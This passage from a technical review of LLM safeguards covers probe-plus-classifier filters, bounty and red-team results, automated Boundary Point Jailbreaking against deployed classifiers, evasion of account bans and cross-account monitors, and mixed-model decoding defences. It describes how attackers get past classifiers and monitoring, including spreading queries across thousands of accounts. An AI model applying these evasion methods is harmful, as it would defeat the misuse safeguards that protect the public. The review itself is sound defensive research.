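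Training a probe to watch an answer in progress is awkward, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. If an exchange starts innocently and turns harmful later, the label is "harmful" from the first word, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving each token its own weight in the training penalty:

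penalty = Σ<sub>t</sub> v<sub>t</sub> × error<sub>t</sub>, where v<sub>t</sub> = exp(z<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(z<sub>s</sub>)

The error at token t measures how far the probe's probability is from the label, and z<sub>t</sub> is the logit averaged over the latest 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from triggering a block. The weight v<sub>t</sub> is large where the probe gives a high probability of harm and tiny where it gives a low one. Training therefore penalizes the probe only slightly for rating the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

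Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, excluding those by testers whose work they had used to train classifiers. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe on its own. It did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the large one. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which the general refusal rate may not show.

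### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

In the finished system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, which reads the text of the exchange. The system then combines their logits:

z = 0.55 × z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × z<sub>classifier</sub>

and blocks the exchange if z is too high. Since the probe is nearly free, the cost is about 5.5% of running the external classifier on everything, compared with 43% for the cascade. This is the eightfold saving in the table. Anthropic puts the extra computing cost at roughly 1% for a model like Claude Opus 4.

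On the recorded attacks, averaging the probe's scores with the large classifier's worked better than using either alone. Averaging the large classifier's scores with the small one's used more compute and helped less. To investigate why, Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each model's harmfulness scores and compared the rankings. The rankings from the two external classifiers were more alike than those from the large classifier and the probe.

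The probe learned from the same pool of examples as the external classifiers, and another Anthropic classifier supplied its labels, so different training data probably isn't the explanation. Both external classifiers are language models that read the text, while the probe reads Claude's activations as it answers. To answer a disguised question usefully, Claude has to work out what it means, and its activations may then reveal that meaning even when a smaller model reading the text would miss it. That would make the probe useful against encoded requests like those in Ball and colleagues' experiments. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

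Two models could also rank most attacks differently and still both miss the few most dangerous ones.

Averaging has its own weakness, because an extreme enough score from one model can override the other's. Suppose the probe rates an exchange 99% likely to be harmful, but an attacker's wording makes the external classifier rate it 0.1% likely. The weighted average of the logits corresponds to a probability of only 36%. McKenzie and colleagues' attack caused swings nearly that large in the filters of their open pipeline. Anthropic hasn't published its threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether its system would block an exchange with this score.

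### How reliable the figures are

The comparison of ensembles has two flaws. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight for each pair of models using the same recorded attacks they then tested the pair on, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. This effect is probably small, because they chose only one number for each pair, and equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the large classifier. The larger flaw is that the test was static, and nobody had designed the recorded attacks to fool a probe and a classifier together. PIGuard also looked perfect in a static test, but not when Nasr and colleagues attacked it adaptively.

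Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final output. That may be true for attackers who see only the model's answers, but the recorded attacks can't show it. In He and colleagues' image experiments, an attacker with full access fooled the whole system, including a detector that read a classifier's inner layers.

The tests with paid attackers were adaptive, but they produced very few successes. The table below adds a 95% confidence interval to each rate, assuming that weaknesses are found at random and at a constant rate.

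| Design | Weaknesses found | Queries | Rate per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The newest design's interval includes the oldest design's rate, as do the other two intervals. If the oldest and newest designs were equally easy to break, the newest would do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. One more successful attack on the newest design would have doubled its rate and put it above the cascade's.

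In 993,000 queries, testers found eight weaknesses in the three newer designs combined, less than half the rate for the two separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about 4.5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably more robust than the old one, but the data don't show how the three compare with each other, so they don't show that adding the probe made the system harder for people to break.

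These calculations treat the queries as independent, but a few skilled testers may have made most of the discoveries, so the true uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two designs. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged testers from reporting partial successes.

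Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Participants in the 2025 public challenge found only one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a test of 1,736 hours would find none about 63% of the time, so the newer result is only weak evidence of an improvement.

The compute savings are much better established, because Anthropic measured them on large amounts of real traffic. Refusals fell less steadily than compute use. Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the original 0.38%, but the retrained version of the old two-classifier design had already reached 0.073%. The newest system also refuses slightly more often than the two designs immediately before it.

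### The same design on Anthropic's 2026 models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its *System Card* (2026) describes new cyberattack classifiers that follow the same plan, in which a probe checks all traffic and an external classifier helps decide the suspicious cases. On most Anthropic products, a flagged request goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer.

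Several groups tried to break these safeguards, some of them on a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same protection.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an attack on an earlier version | One working browser exploit, and jailbreaks for several simpler tasks |
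| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

As with the cascade, the UK institute's specialists got further in a few hours than the public did in about 1,000 hours. Bounty participants also faced restrictions that a real attacker might not: they couldn't automate their attacks through a programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The UK institute described its results as interim and was still trying to extend its attack when Fable 5 came out.

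Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could go back and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. The drop doesn't measure how much the classifiers themselves had improved, because Anthropic had also made them much stricter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. CMOtech UK reported that fewer than 5% of sessions at launch involved a switch to the weaker model. Without comparing the old and new classifiers at the same rate of false refusals, nobody can tell how much of the drop Anthropic could have achieved by making the old ones stricter.

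The US government placed export controls on the model three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Their method had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. It found that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

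Fable 5 launched with a filter so broad that it blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retraining the classifier, cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gives no attack success rate from before or after the change.

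As of the end of June, no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 was known. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, reported that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, though this does not rule out less severe ones. Critical is the highest of five levels on a draft scale that Anthropic published in July, which scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

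## Automated search against deployed classifiers, and monitoring across queries

In November 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated search to get past the classifiers around two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The only feedback the search received from each query was whether a classifier had flagged it. Davies and colleagues published the method, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February 2026. The few earlier reported successes against Anthropic's classifiers all relied on people to find the jailbreak or help find it.

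### What the search cost and what it got

Davies and colleagues tested the attack the search found on long questions about biological misuse that the search had not used. They scored each answer by how many specific technical details it contained. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%.

| System | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best score within 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
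| The same, with simple follow-up prompting | 660,000 | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The averages include only attempts that produced an answer, so they would be lower if blocked attempts counted as zero. The table also can't show which company's classifier was weaker, because the two systems were tested on different questions.

The search used only a few questions, but the jailbreak it found worked on many others, so it was universal. Anthropic confirmed that it would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in the company's bounty programme. Participants in the company's 2025 public challenge had found only one fully universal jailbreak.

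The search succeeded with very little feedback per query because it collected hundreds of thousands of verdicts and concentrated on queries close to the classifier's dividing line, where a small improvement in the attack could change the verdict. A yes-or-no verdict is most informative when either answer is about equally likely, and the attacker learns almost nothing if the classifier blocks everything.

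### What the price leaves out

The $330 paid for queries, not for the months of research that went into the method. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a blog post about the work, reports that a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers, who would have trouble reproducing it.

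Davies and colleagues also used accounts that were exempt from bans. Their search triggered many flags, and they expect an ordinary account would have lost access long before the search finished.

The search attacked only the classifiers. The researchers used a simple handwritten jailbreak to stop the main models from refusing, so the complete attack wasn't fully automatic. This is a small gap in the result, since people routinely find jailbreaks for main models. As in McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack, each component needed its own attack.

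Davies and colleagues withheld some details of the method and released neither the attack text nor any code. They watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the search from the public paper, and concluded that this would take substantial further research. They told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it and developed countermeasures. The scores therefore describe the classifiers as they were in November 2025. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards around newer models from the same two companies held in tests in July 2026.

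Anthropic's early work on countermeasures suggested three ways to make a single classifier harder to attack by automated search. Probes like the one in its newest design may resist this attack better than classifiers that read text. Training a classifier on successful attacks may help it recognise new ones. Choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each query may also help, even though the attack can beat either one alone.

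Choosing between the classifiers at random probably helps by making the feedback unreliable. An attempt may get through only because the more lenient classifier happened to check it, so the attacker has to repeat queries to be sure, and every repeat risks another flag. But an attacker can still look for text that beats both classifiers, as happened with image systems that chose at random among similar models. Anthropic called its analysis preliminary, and Davies and colleagues published no figures for any of the three ideas.

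### Why bans can do what another filter can't

If an operator adds another filter that judges one exchange at a time, the system still gives the attacker a yes or no for every query. The extra filter may lengthen the search, but it doesn't stop it. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many queries or accounts. A single query may look harmless to a classifier, but hundreds of thousands of similar queries, many of them flagged, are hard to mistake for ordinary use.

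An invented example shows how much a ban could change. Suppose an operator bans any account after 100 flags, and the classifiers flag half of the attacker's queries. An account then lasts about 200 queries, or 0.03% of the search against Anthropic's classifiers. To finish, the attacker would need

accounts = N × f / B

where N is the number of queries, f is the share that the classifiers flag, and B is the number of flags that leads to a ban. This comes to 660,000 × 0.5 / 100, or 3,300 accounts. The search against GPT-5 would need 4,000. Davies and colleagues don't report the real share of flagged queries. At one in ten, the two searches would need 660 and 800 accounts.

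The attacker would have to open or buy all these accounts without the operator linking them, for example through a shared payment card or network address. Even at a hypothetical $1 per account, 3,300 accounts would cost ten times as much as the queries.

A per-account query limit is less effective against an attacker with many accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 660 days to send 660,000 queries, but 3,300 accounts sending 200 each could do it in a day.

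The operator could also ban accounts sooner. A ban after five flags would raise the number of accounts an attacker needs from 3,300 to 66,000. If the classifiers flag 0.05% of an ordinary user's harmless queries, that user would send 10,000 harmless queries, on average, before reaching five flags. A vaccine researcher whose questions get flagged 5% of the time would reach five flags after 100. With such a low threshold, the operator would need to have people review cases before banning anyone, or give known researchers separate access.

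Some attackers can get thousands of accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, cites a campaign that Anthropic traced to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The people behind it were copying Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers, not looking for jailbreaks. If each account were allowed 100 flags, that many accounts could draw 2.4 million flags before all were banned, three times as many as the search against GPT-5 would produce if the classifier flagged every query. Bans would therefore stop an attacker with one account or a few dozen, but an organisation with thousands could get around them unless the operator also linked the accounts to each other.

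### Connecting queries from different accounts

An operator can detect some misuse only by looking at several accounts or sessions together. In one case, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against 30 targets around the world and split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

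Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while requests are still arriving. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups similar requests from different accounts, and when a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. This is a cascade whose second stage receives evidence that no single exchange contains.

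The researchers tested the new monitor on hacking tasks that an AI agent had divided among several accounts. At a modest rate of false alarms, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks, though it caught nearly all attacks that divided a task within one conversation. The new monitor caught the attacks spread across accounts about 30% earlier than the ordinary one and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts.

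These tests used simulated traffic, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A large company's traffic would contain far more harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

Khilar's experiments with real chatbot conversations show why. Harmless users also behave alike, for example when hundreds of students ask about the same homework or a company tests a model from several accounts. A monitor can detect a campaign only if

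campaign's score > B<sub>α</sub>

where the score measures how unusually alike a group of accounts is. The threshold B<sub>α</sub> is the level that the most distinctive harmless group exceeds in only a share α of weeks, such as 1%. A stricter limit on false alarms means a higher threshold, which lets more campaigns pass.

In Khilar's tests, 50 accounts worked together to collect a model's answers. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, but the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts it watched. When the attackers controlled 2.5% of accounts or fewer, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms. The 3,300 accounts in the example above would be 0.33% of a million users.

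A jailbreak search should be easier to notice than the campaigns Khilar studied, because it keeps setting off the classifiers, while those campaigns consisted of questions that looked legitimate. An operator could look for connections among only the flagged accounts. Khilar's monitor used only the content of the queries, but payment or network information might also reveal some of a campaign's accounts. When Khilar gave the monitor a list of 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could find 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. That result assumed a known campaign size and an ideal threshold, so a company would probably do worse.

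Time matters too. If a campaign differs from ordinary traffic by a small but steady amount, Khilar shows that even the best monitor needs on average about

weeks to detection ≈ ln(1/α) / D

where α is again the false-alarm rate and D measures how much each week's scores differ from those of a normal week. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks, and halving D doubles the wait. A campaign that copies a model may last that long. A jailbreak search could be over much sooner, so a monitor has to recognise it from a much stronger signal or arrive too late.

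Monitors of this kind also need to be tested against attacks adapted to them. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor that judges groups of similar queries cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77% to 0%. Attacks adapted to such monitors, however, succeeded up to 100% of the time. The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as a classifier that judged each query separately. Three of the researchers had also worked on Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

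Sabolić and colleagues' result shows that grouping queries by similarity isn't enough on its own, and that an operator also needs evidence an attacker can't change by rewording a query, such as how somebody opened and paid for an account. They built this monitor from general-purpose models and gave it no information about accounts, so their result doesn't measure any company's defences or the effect of bans.

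Monitoring across queries also requires an operator to store them for a while, which conflicts with the privacy terms of some business customers. Anthropic offers some of these customers zero data retention, meaning it doesn't store their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that stores the data in a cloud account the customer controls. The company argues that attackers who have stolen a customer's login details are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A stolen account also has a real customer's history and payment details, so the information that exposes newly opened accounts may not help. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported in November that the system had entered public beta and could flag misuse spread over many requests.

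### Does getting past the filters make the answers worse?

An attack that gets past every filter is of little use if the model's answers become too poor to help. Earlier attacks on Anthropic's classifiers often had this effect. Cunningham and colleagues tried two that broke up the question and disguised the answer, and measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer options each. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Random guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's usefulness. They warned that later attacks would probably reduce accuracy less, because the drops from these two differed so much.

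Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study by Anthropic researchers published in May, confirmed this. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the relative loss,

loss = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

By this measure, the two earlier attacks had reduced Opus 4's accuracy by about 56% and 34%. The new tests used five sets of questions in biology and other sciences. In these tests, the average jailbreak reduced accuracy by 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, but by only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, when Opus 4.6 had as much time to reason as it could use.

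Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that hide a question in a code. The model has to decode the question before it can answer, and stronger models can read codes that weaker ones can't. Longer and more complicated jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more, and the drop was larger on questions that required several steps of reasoning than on those that mostly tested knowledge.

On the three models that Anthropic protected with its classifiers, Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded the current classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The next best attack evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the three models, and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some complicated codes also evaded it often, but reduced accuracy by about a third. The evasion rates come from only 25 harmful prompts, so each prompt accounts for four percentage points,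 but the gap between Boundary Point Jailbreaking and most of the other attacks is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the search finds text that misleads the classifier without changing the question, so the main model can ignore the extra text and answer normally. Versions of the attack that fooled the classifier more thoroughly didn't reduce the main model's accuracy any further. But in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, the text that fooled the filters also distracted the main model, which was much smaller. The new results suggest that stronger models may lack this accidental protection.

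Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less capable. Their tests covered only Claude models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Multiple-choice questions are also a much easier test than a long project. In a preliminary experiment in which Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

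## Two models choosing each word together

In mixed-model decoding, two models choose each token of the answer together, whereas a filter judges text that is already written. Both models read the user's whole message, so neither is as isolated from an attacker as an output filter that sees only the answer.

A model gives each possible next token a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The system either takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The opening of a response matters most for safety, because a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to help, while one that starts by refusing usually stops there.

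### Averaging or multiplying the probabilities

Let P<sub>1</sub>(x) and P<sub>2</sub>(x) be the probabilities that two models give to token x, and let w be a weight between 0 and 1. Averaging gives

P(x) = w × P<sub>1</sub>(x) + (1 − w) × P<sub>2</sub>(x)

and multiplying gives

P(x) = P<sub>1</sub>(x)<sup>w</sup> × P<sub>2</sub>(x)<sup>1−w</sup> / Z

where Z is the total over all tokens, which makes the results add up to 1 again. Multiplying probabilities is the same as averaging their logarithms.

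*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains the difference in terms of random draws. Equal averaging amounts to picking one model at random and using its token. Multiplying the probabilities without the exponents amounts to drawing a token from each model and keeping it only if the two match. A token that one model strongly favours can therefore still be chosen under averaging, but under multiplication the other model can make it unlikely.

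An early use of multiplication was to reduce toxic language. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a method called DExperts, which combines a base model with an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text:

P(x) ∝ P<sub>base</sub>(x) × (P<sub>expert</sub>(x) / P<sub>anti</sub>(x))<sup>α</sup>

If α is 1 and the anti-expert assigns a word ten times the probability that the expert does, the word's weight falls to a tenth of its original value.

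Suppose the answer to a harmful request can open in only two ways, by complying or by refusing. The base model gives complying a probability of 0.60, and a safety-tuned model gives it 0.01. Equal averaging gives 0.305. Equal multiplication gives √(0.60 × 0.01) ≈ 0.077 for complying and √(0.40 × 0.99) ≈ 0.629 for refusing. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives complying a probability of 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.629), or about 0.11, so with multiplication the safety-tuned model can nearly block the harmful opening.

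| Probability of complying | Base model | Safety-tuned model | Averaged | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.305 | 0.11 |
| Attack moves the base model only | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.23 |
| Attack moves both | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Attack makes the base model almost certain | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.91 |

An attack that moves both models removes the veto and makes the mixture refuse less often than the safety-tuned model alone, which would still refuse 70% of the time. In the last row, the base model outweighs the safety-tuned model because multiplying probabilities gives more weight to whichever model is more extreme. With only two options, multiplying probabilities is the same as averaging logits, so the combined probe and classifier around Claude has this weakness too.

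A near-veto is also weak protection if the system draws tokens at random. If each try has a 0.11 chance of a harmful opening, ten tries have a 69% chance of producing at least one. Greedy decoding would refuse every time, since 0.11 is below one half.

### SafeDecoding

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) combined a model with a copy of itself trained to refuse more often. They had noticed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, the first words of a refusal are usually among the model's most likely openings.

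To make the copy, they put 36 harmful questions to the original model, kept the answers that GPT-4 recognised as clear refusals, and trained on those. This took at most 72 examples and less than a minute. When a user's message arrives, the system lists each model's k most likely tokens, with k just large enough for the lists to share at least five. It then scores each shared token:

score(x) = P<sub>base</sub>(x) + α × (P<sub>tuned</sub>(x) − P<sub>base</sub>(x))

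With α between 0 and 1, this would be an average. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which counts the tuned copy three times and subtracts the base model twice. They apply the rule only to the first two tokens and then let the base model continue alone, so the defence adds just 3% to 7% to the time per token.

In the worked example, complying scores −1.17 and refusing scores 2.17. Even after the attack that moves the models to 0.90 and 0.30, complying scores −0.90 and the system still refuses. To make it comply, the attacker would have to push the tuned copy above about 0.77. SafeDecoding therefore has a much stronger veto than an equal mixture, but it depends heavily on the tuned copy.

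The results for Vicuna, whose own safety training is weak, fit this. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Vicuna alone | Tuned copy alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, a gradient-guided search | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoDAN, an evolutionary search | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| PAIR, rewriting by another model | 88% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception, a ready-made template | 100% | 0% | 0% |

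The tuned copy already stopped most of the attacks, but it refused many harmless requests and scored only 3.46 out of 10 on a general test of helpfulness. SafeDecoding scored 6.63, nearly as high as the original model's 6.70, so mixing mainly restored the usefulness that the extra training had reduced. Mixing also worked better than using the copy as a guard model. When Xu and colleagues had the copy classify requests instead, between 8% and 98% of the same attacks succeeded.

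Some of these rates may be too low, because Xu and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase. They report that in 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then helped. On Guanaco, another open model, one attack succeeded only 2% of the time by this count, yet GPT-4 rated the answers' harmfulness at an average of 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. The defence was also much weaker on Dolphin, an "uncensored" model, where the six jailbreak methods still had success rates between 24% and 100%.

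Later tests found less protection. In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine published attacks on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and SafeDecoding reduced the average success rate from 34% to 18%. It didn't help against DeepInception, which succeeded 42% of the time without the defence and 44% with it. Reminding the model in the prompt to behave responsibly reduced the average to 6%, but the model then refused 22% of harmless requests, compared with 6% with SafeDecoding. The side effects vary by model. On Qwen3.5-4B, SafeDecoding raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 15.6%.

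Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tested attacks that supply the first words of the model's answer. With 20 harmful tokens supplied, the attack succeeded on 68.79% of requests to Vicuna, with or without SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding's tuned copy of the model had learned to open with a refusal, which doesn't help much once the answer has started.

### Would one attack fool both models?

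A mixture adds the most protection when an attack that works on one model fails on the other. This is less likely when one model is a safety-tuned copy of the other, because the two share an architecture, a vocabulary and nearly all their training. The copy's extra minute of training mostly changes how readily it refuses, so a request whose wording disguises its purpose well enough to get past the original may well get past the copy too.

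Prompts that succeeded at least 88% of the time on Vicuna succeeded at most 18% of the time on the tuned copy, which seems to contradict this. But a model that refuses many harmless requests will also block some attacks without detecting them. The attack prompts had also been made for the original model alone. In the image experiments, an attacker could fool all the detectors at once even though attacks carried over poorly between them.

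A second model from a different family, trained on different data, might share fewer weaknesses with the first. But combining the two is difficult because each family divides text into tokens differently. If "unhelpful" is one token in one model and two in the other, there is no matching pair of probabilities to combine.

*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gets around this by turning the safe model's 50 most likely tokens into text and splitting that text with the other model's vocabulary. When the models come from different families, about 12% of the tokens have no single-token equivalent, and the standard version drops them. The system averages the two models' probabilities for the first few tokens, writes three candidate answers, and has a small judge model pick the safest.

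Chawla and colleagues used one small Qwen model to protect five other models that had little safety training or had lost it through specialisation. On average, refusals rose from 38% to 92% on AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised, they rose by only 1.5 points, to 21%. The same disguises may have fooled the Qwen model, in which case using a model from another family didn't help much.

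Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 5.6% to 40% on one test with Llama-3.1-8B. The guard model Llama Guard stopped more of the plain requests than the mixture did, but it wrongly refused about 35% of a difficult set of harmless requests, while the mixture refused 22%. Writing three candidates made the system about five times slower.

Answer quality drops when the safe model is much weaker than the one it protects. Wang and colleagues mixed the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 with a safety-trained model of 1.1 billion weights. With a fixed rule, they couldn't get both good answers and good protection. Their system therefore tracks how often the small model's proposed tokens survive the mixing. It favours the large model's choices while the two mostly agree, and accepts more of the small model's when agreement drops. This reduced the success rate of the 20-token attack from 32% to 5%, but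 the score on school mathematics problems still fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

*SafeThinker* (2026) also treats disagreement as a warning, and lets the safety-trained model choose a token alone when the two models' probabilities differ too much. An attack that shifts both models' probabilities in the same direction would avoid both the warning and the veto.

Other rules do the opposite of a veto, keeping a token likely if either model rates it highly. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes one such rule, a step in a method called SafeInfer. Used alone, this rule would keep a harmful token likely even if only the less safe model rated it highly.

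### A guarantee based on agreement

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, worked out how much protection agreement can guarantee. Their method compares whole answers instead of single tokens. It has k models, of which it assumes that s are safe, without knowing which. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that answer) / (average of all k probabilities)

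An answer that only one model would be likely to write is therefore usually rejected. After R rejections, the system gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that

P(harmful answer) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

Suppose two of three models each give a harmful answer one time in a million, and R is 10. The system's risk is then at most 1 in 100,000, even if an attacker controls the third model. But if a jailbreak raises the risk of each of the two safe models to 30%, the limit becomes 300%, which guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model during training) than against jailbreaks, because a universal jailbreak often works on many models.

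The method also needs models that would plausibly write the same answer. Two language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, so the system would often return nothing. It is better suited to yes-or-no questions and others with short answers.

### Mixing a robust and an accurate image classifier

*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) proposed a similar mixture for image classifiers, averaging the output probabilities of a robust classifier and an accurate but fragile one. The aim was to recover some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training.

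*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) found that averaging probabilities worked better than averaging logits. An attacker can make the fragile classifier almost certain of a wrong label, and an average limits the damage to that classifier's share of the weight. If the robust classifier has weight α, the mixture is sure to keep the robust classifier's label as long as

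P<sub>robust</sub>(first choice) − P<sub>robust</sub>(second choice) ≥ (1 − α) / α

With α at 0.6, the gap must be at least 0.67. At 0.5 it would have to be 1, so the robust classifier needs more than half the weight to be much use. The same arithmetic applies to the two openings in the worked example. With a weight of 0.6 on the safety-tuned model, greedy decoding would refuse even when the base model is almost certain to comply. Once the attack has raised the safety-tuned model's probability of complying to 0.30, its gap is only 0.40, below the required 0.67, and the guarantee no longer holds.

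Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, improved the mixture by exploiting robust classifiers' tendency to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. They adjusted the robust classifier's scores to widen that difference, so that the mixture follows the robust classifier when its confidence is high and the fragile one when it is low. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's accuracy was 7.86 percentage points higher than the best single robust model's on unaltered pictures and 0.87 points lower on attacked ones.

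This result comes from an adaptive test. Bai and colleagues attacked the mixture with a version of AutoAttack that they had strengthened against their own defence, including a way around a step that has no gradient. The mixture kept most of the robust classifier's protection but added none. In the paired vision encoders, the fragile encoder made the pair as vulnerable as it was itself. That didn't happen here because the fragile model's influence is limited.

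### What an adaptive test would need

Nobody appears to have published a comparably strong test of mixed decoding in language models. The attacks on SafeDecoding and its successors were designed for single models. The supplied openings come closest because they exploit a known gap in the defence, but they are still a fixed attack. Xu and colleagues expected new attacks and suggested choosing α and the number of protected tokens at random. However, attackers have overcome randomness in image classifiers by averaging over it.

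An adaptive attacker would know both models and the mixing rule, and would measure progress on the mixture's output. With open models, the attacker could combine both models' losses, as in the image experiments, using a surrogate gradient for the shared list of tokens. Gradients are unreliable on text, so the test should also include attacks by automated rewriting and by skilled people. Judges would need to read whole answers, because a system that controls only the opening of an answer can refuse there and then help.

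The same attackers should also target the mixture, the safety-tuned model alone, and a good guard model, with all three set to the same false refusal rate. Researchers could then repeat the test with a second model from another family, counting the queries and computing time each attack takes. This would show whether unrelated models are harder to attack together than a model and its copy.

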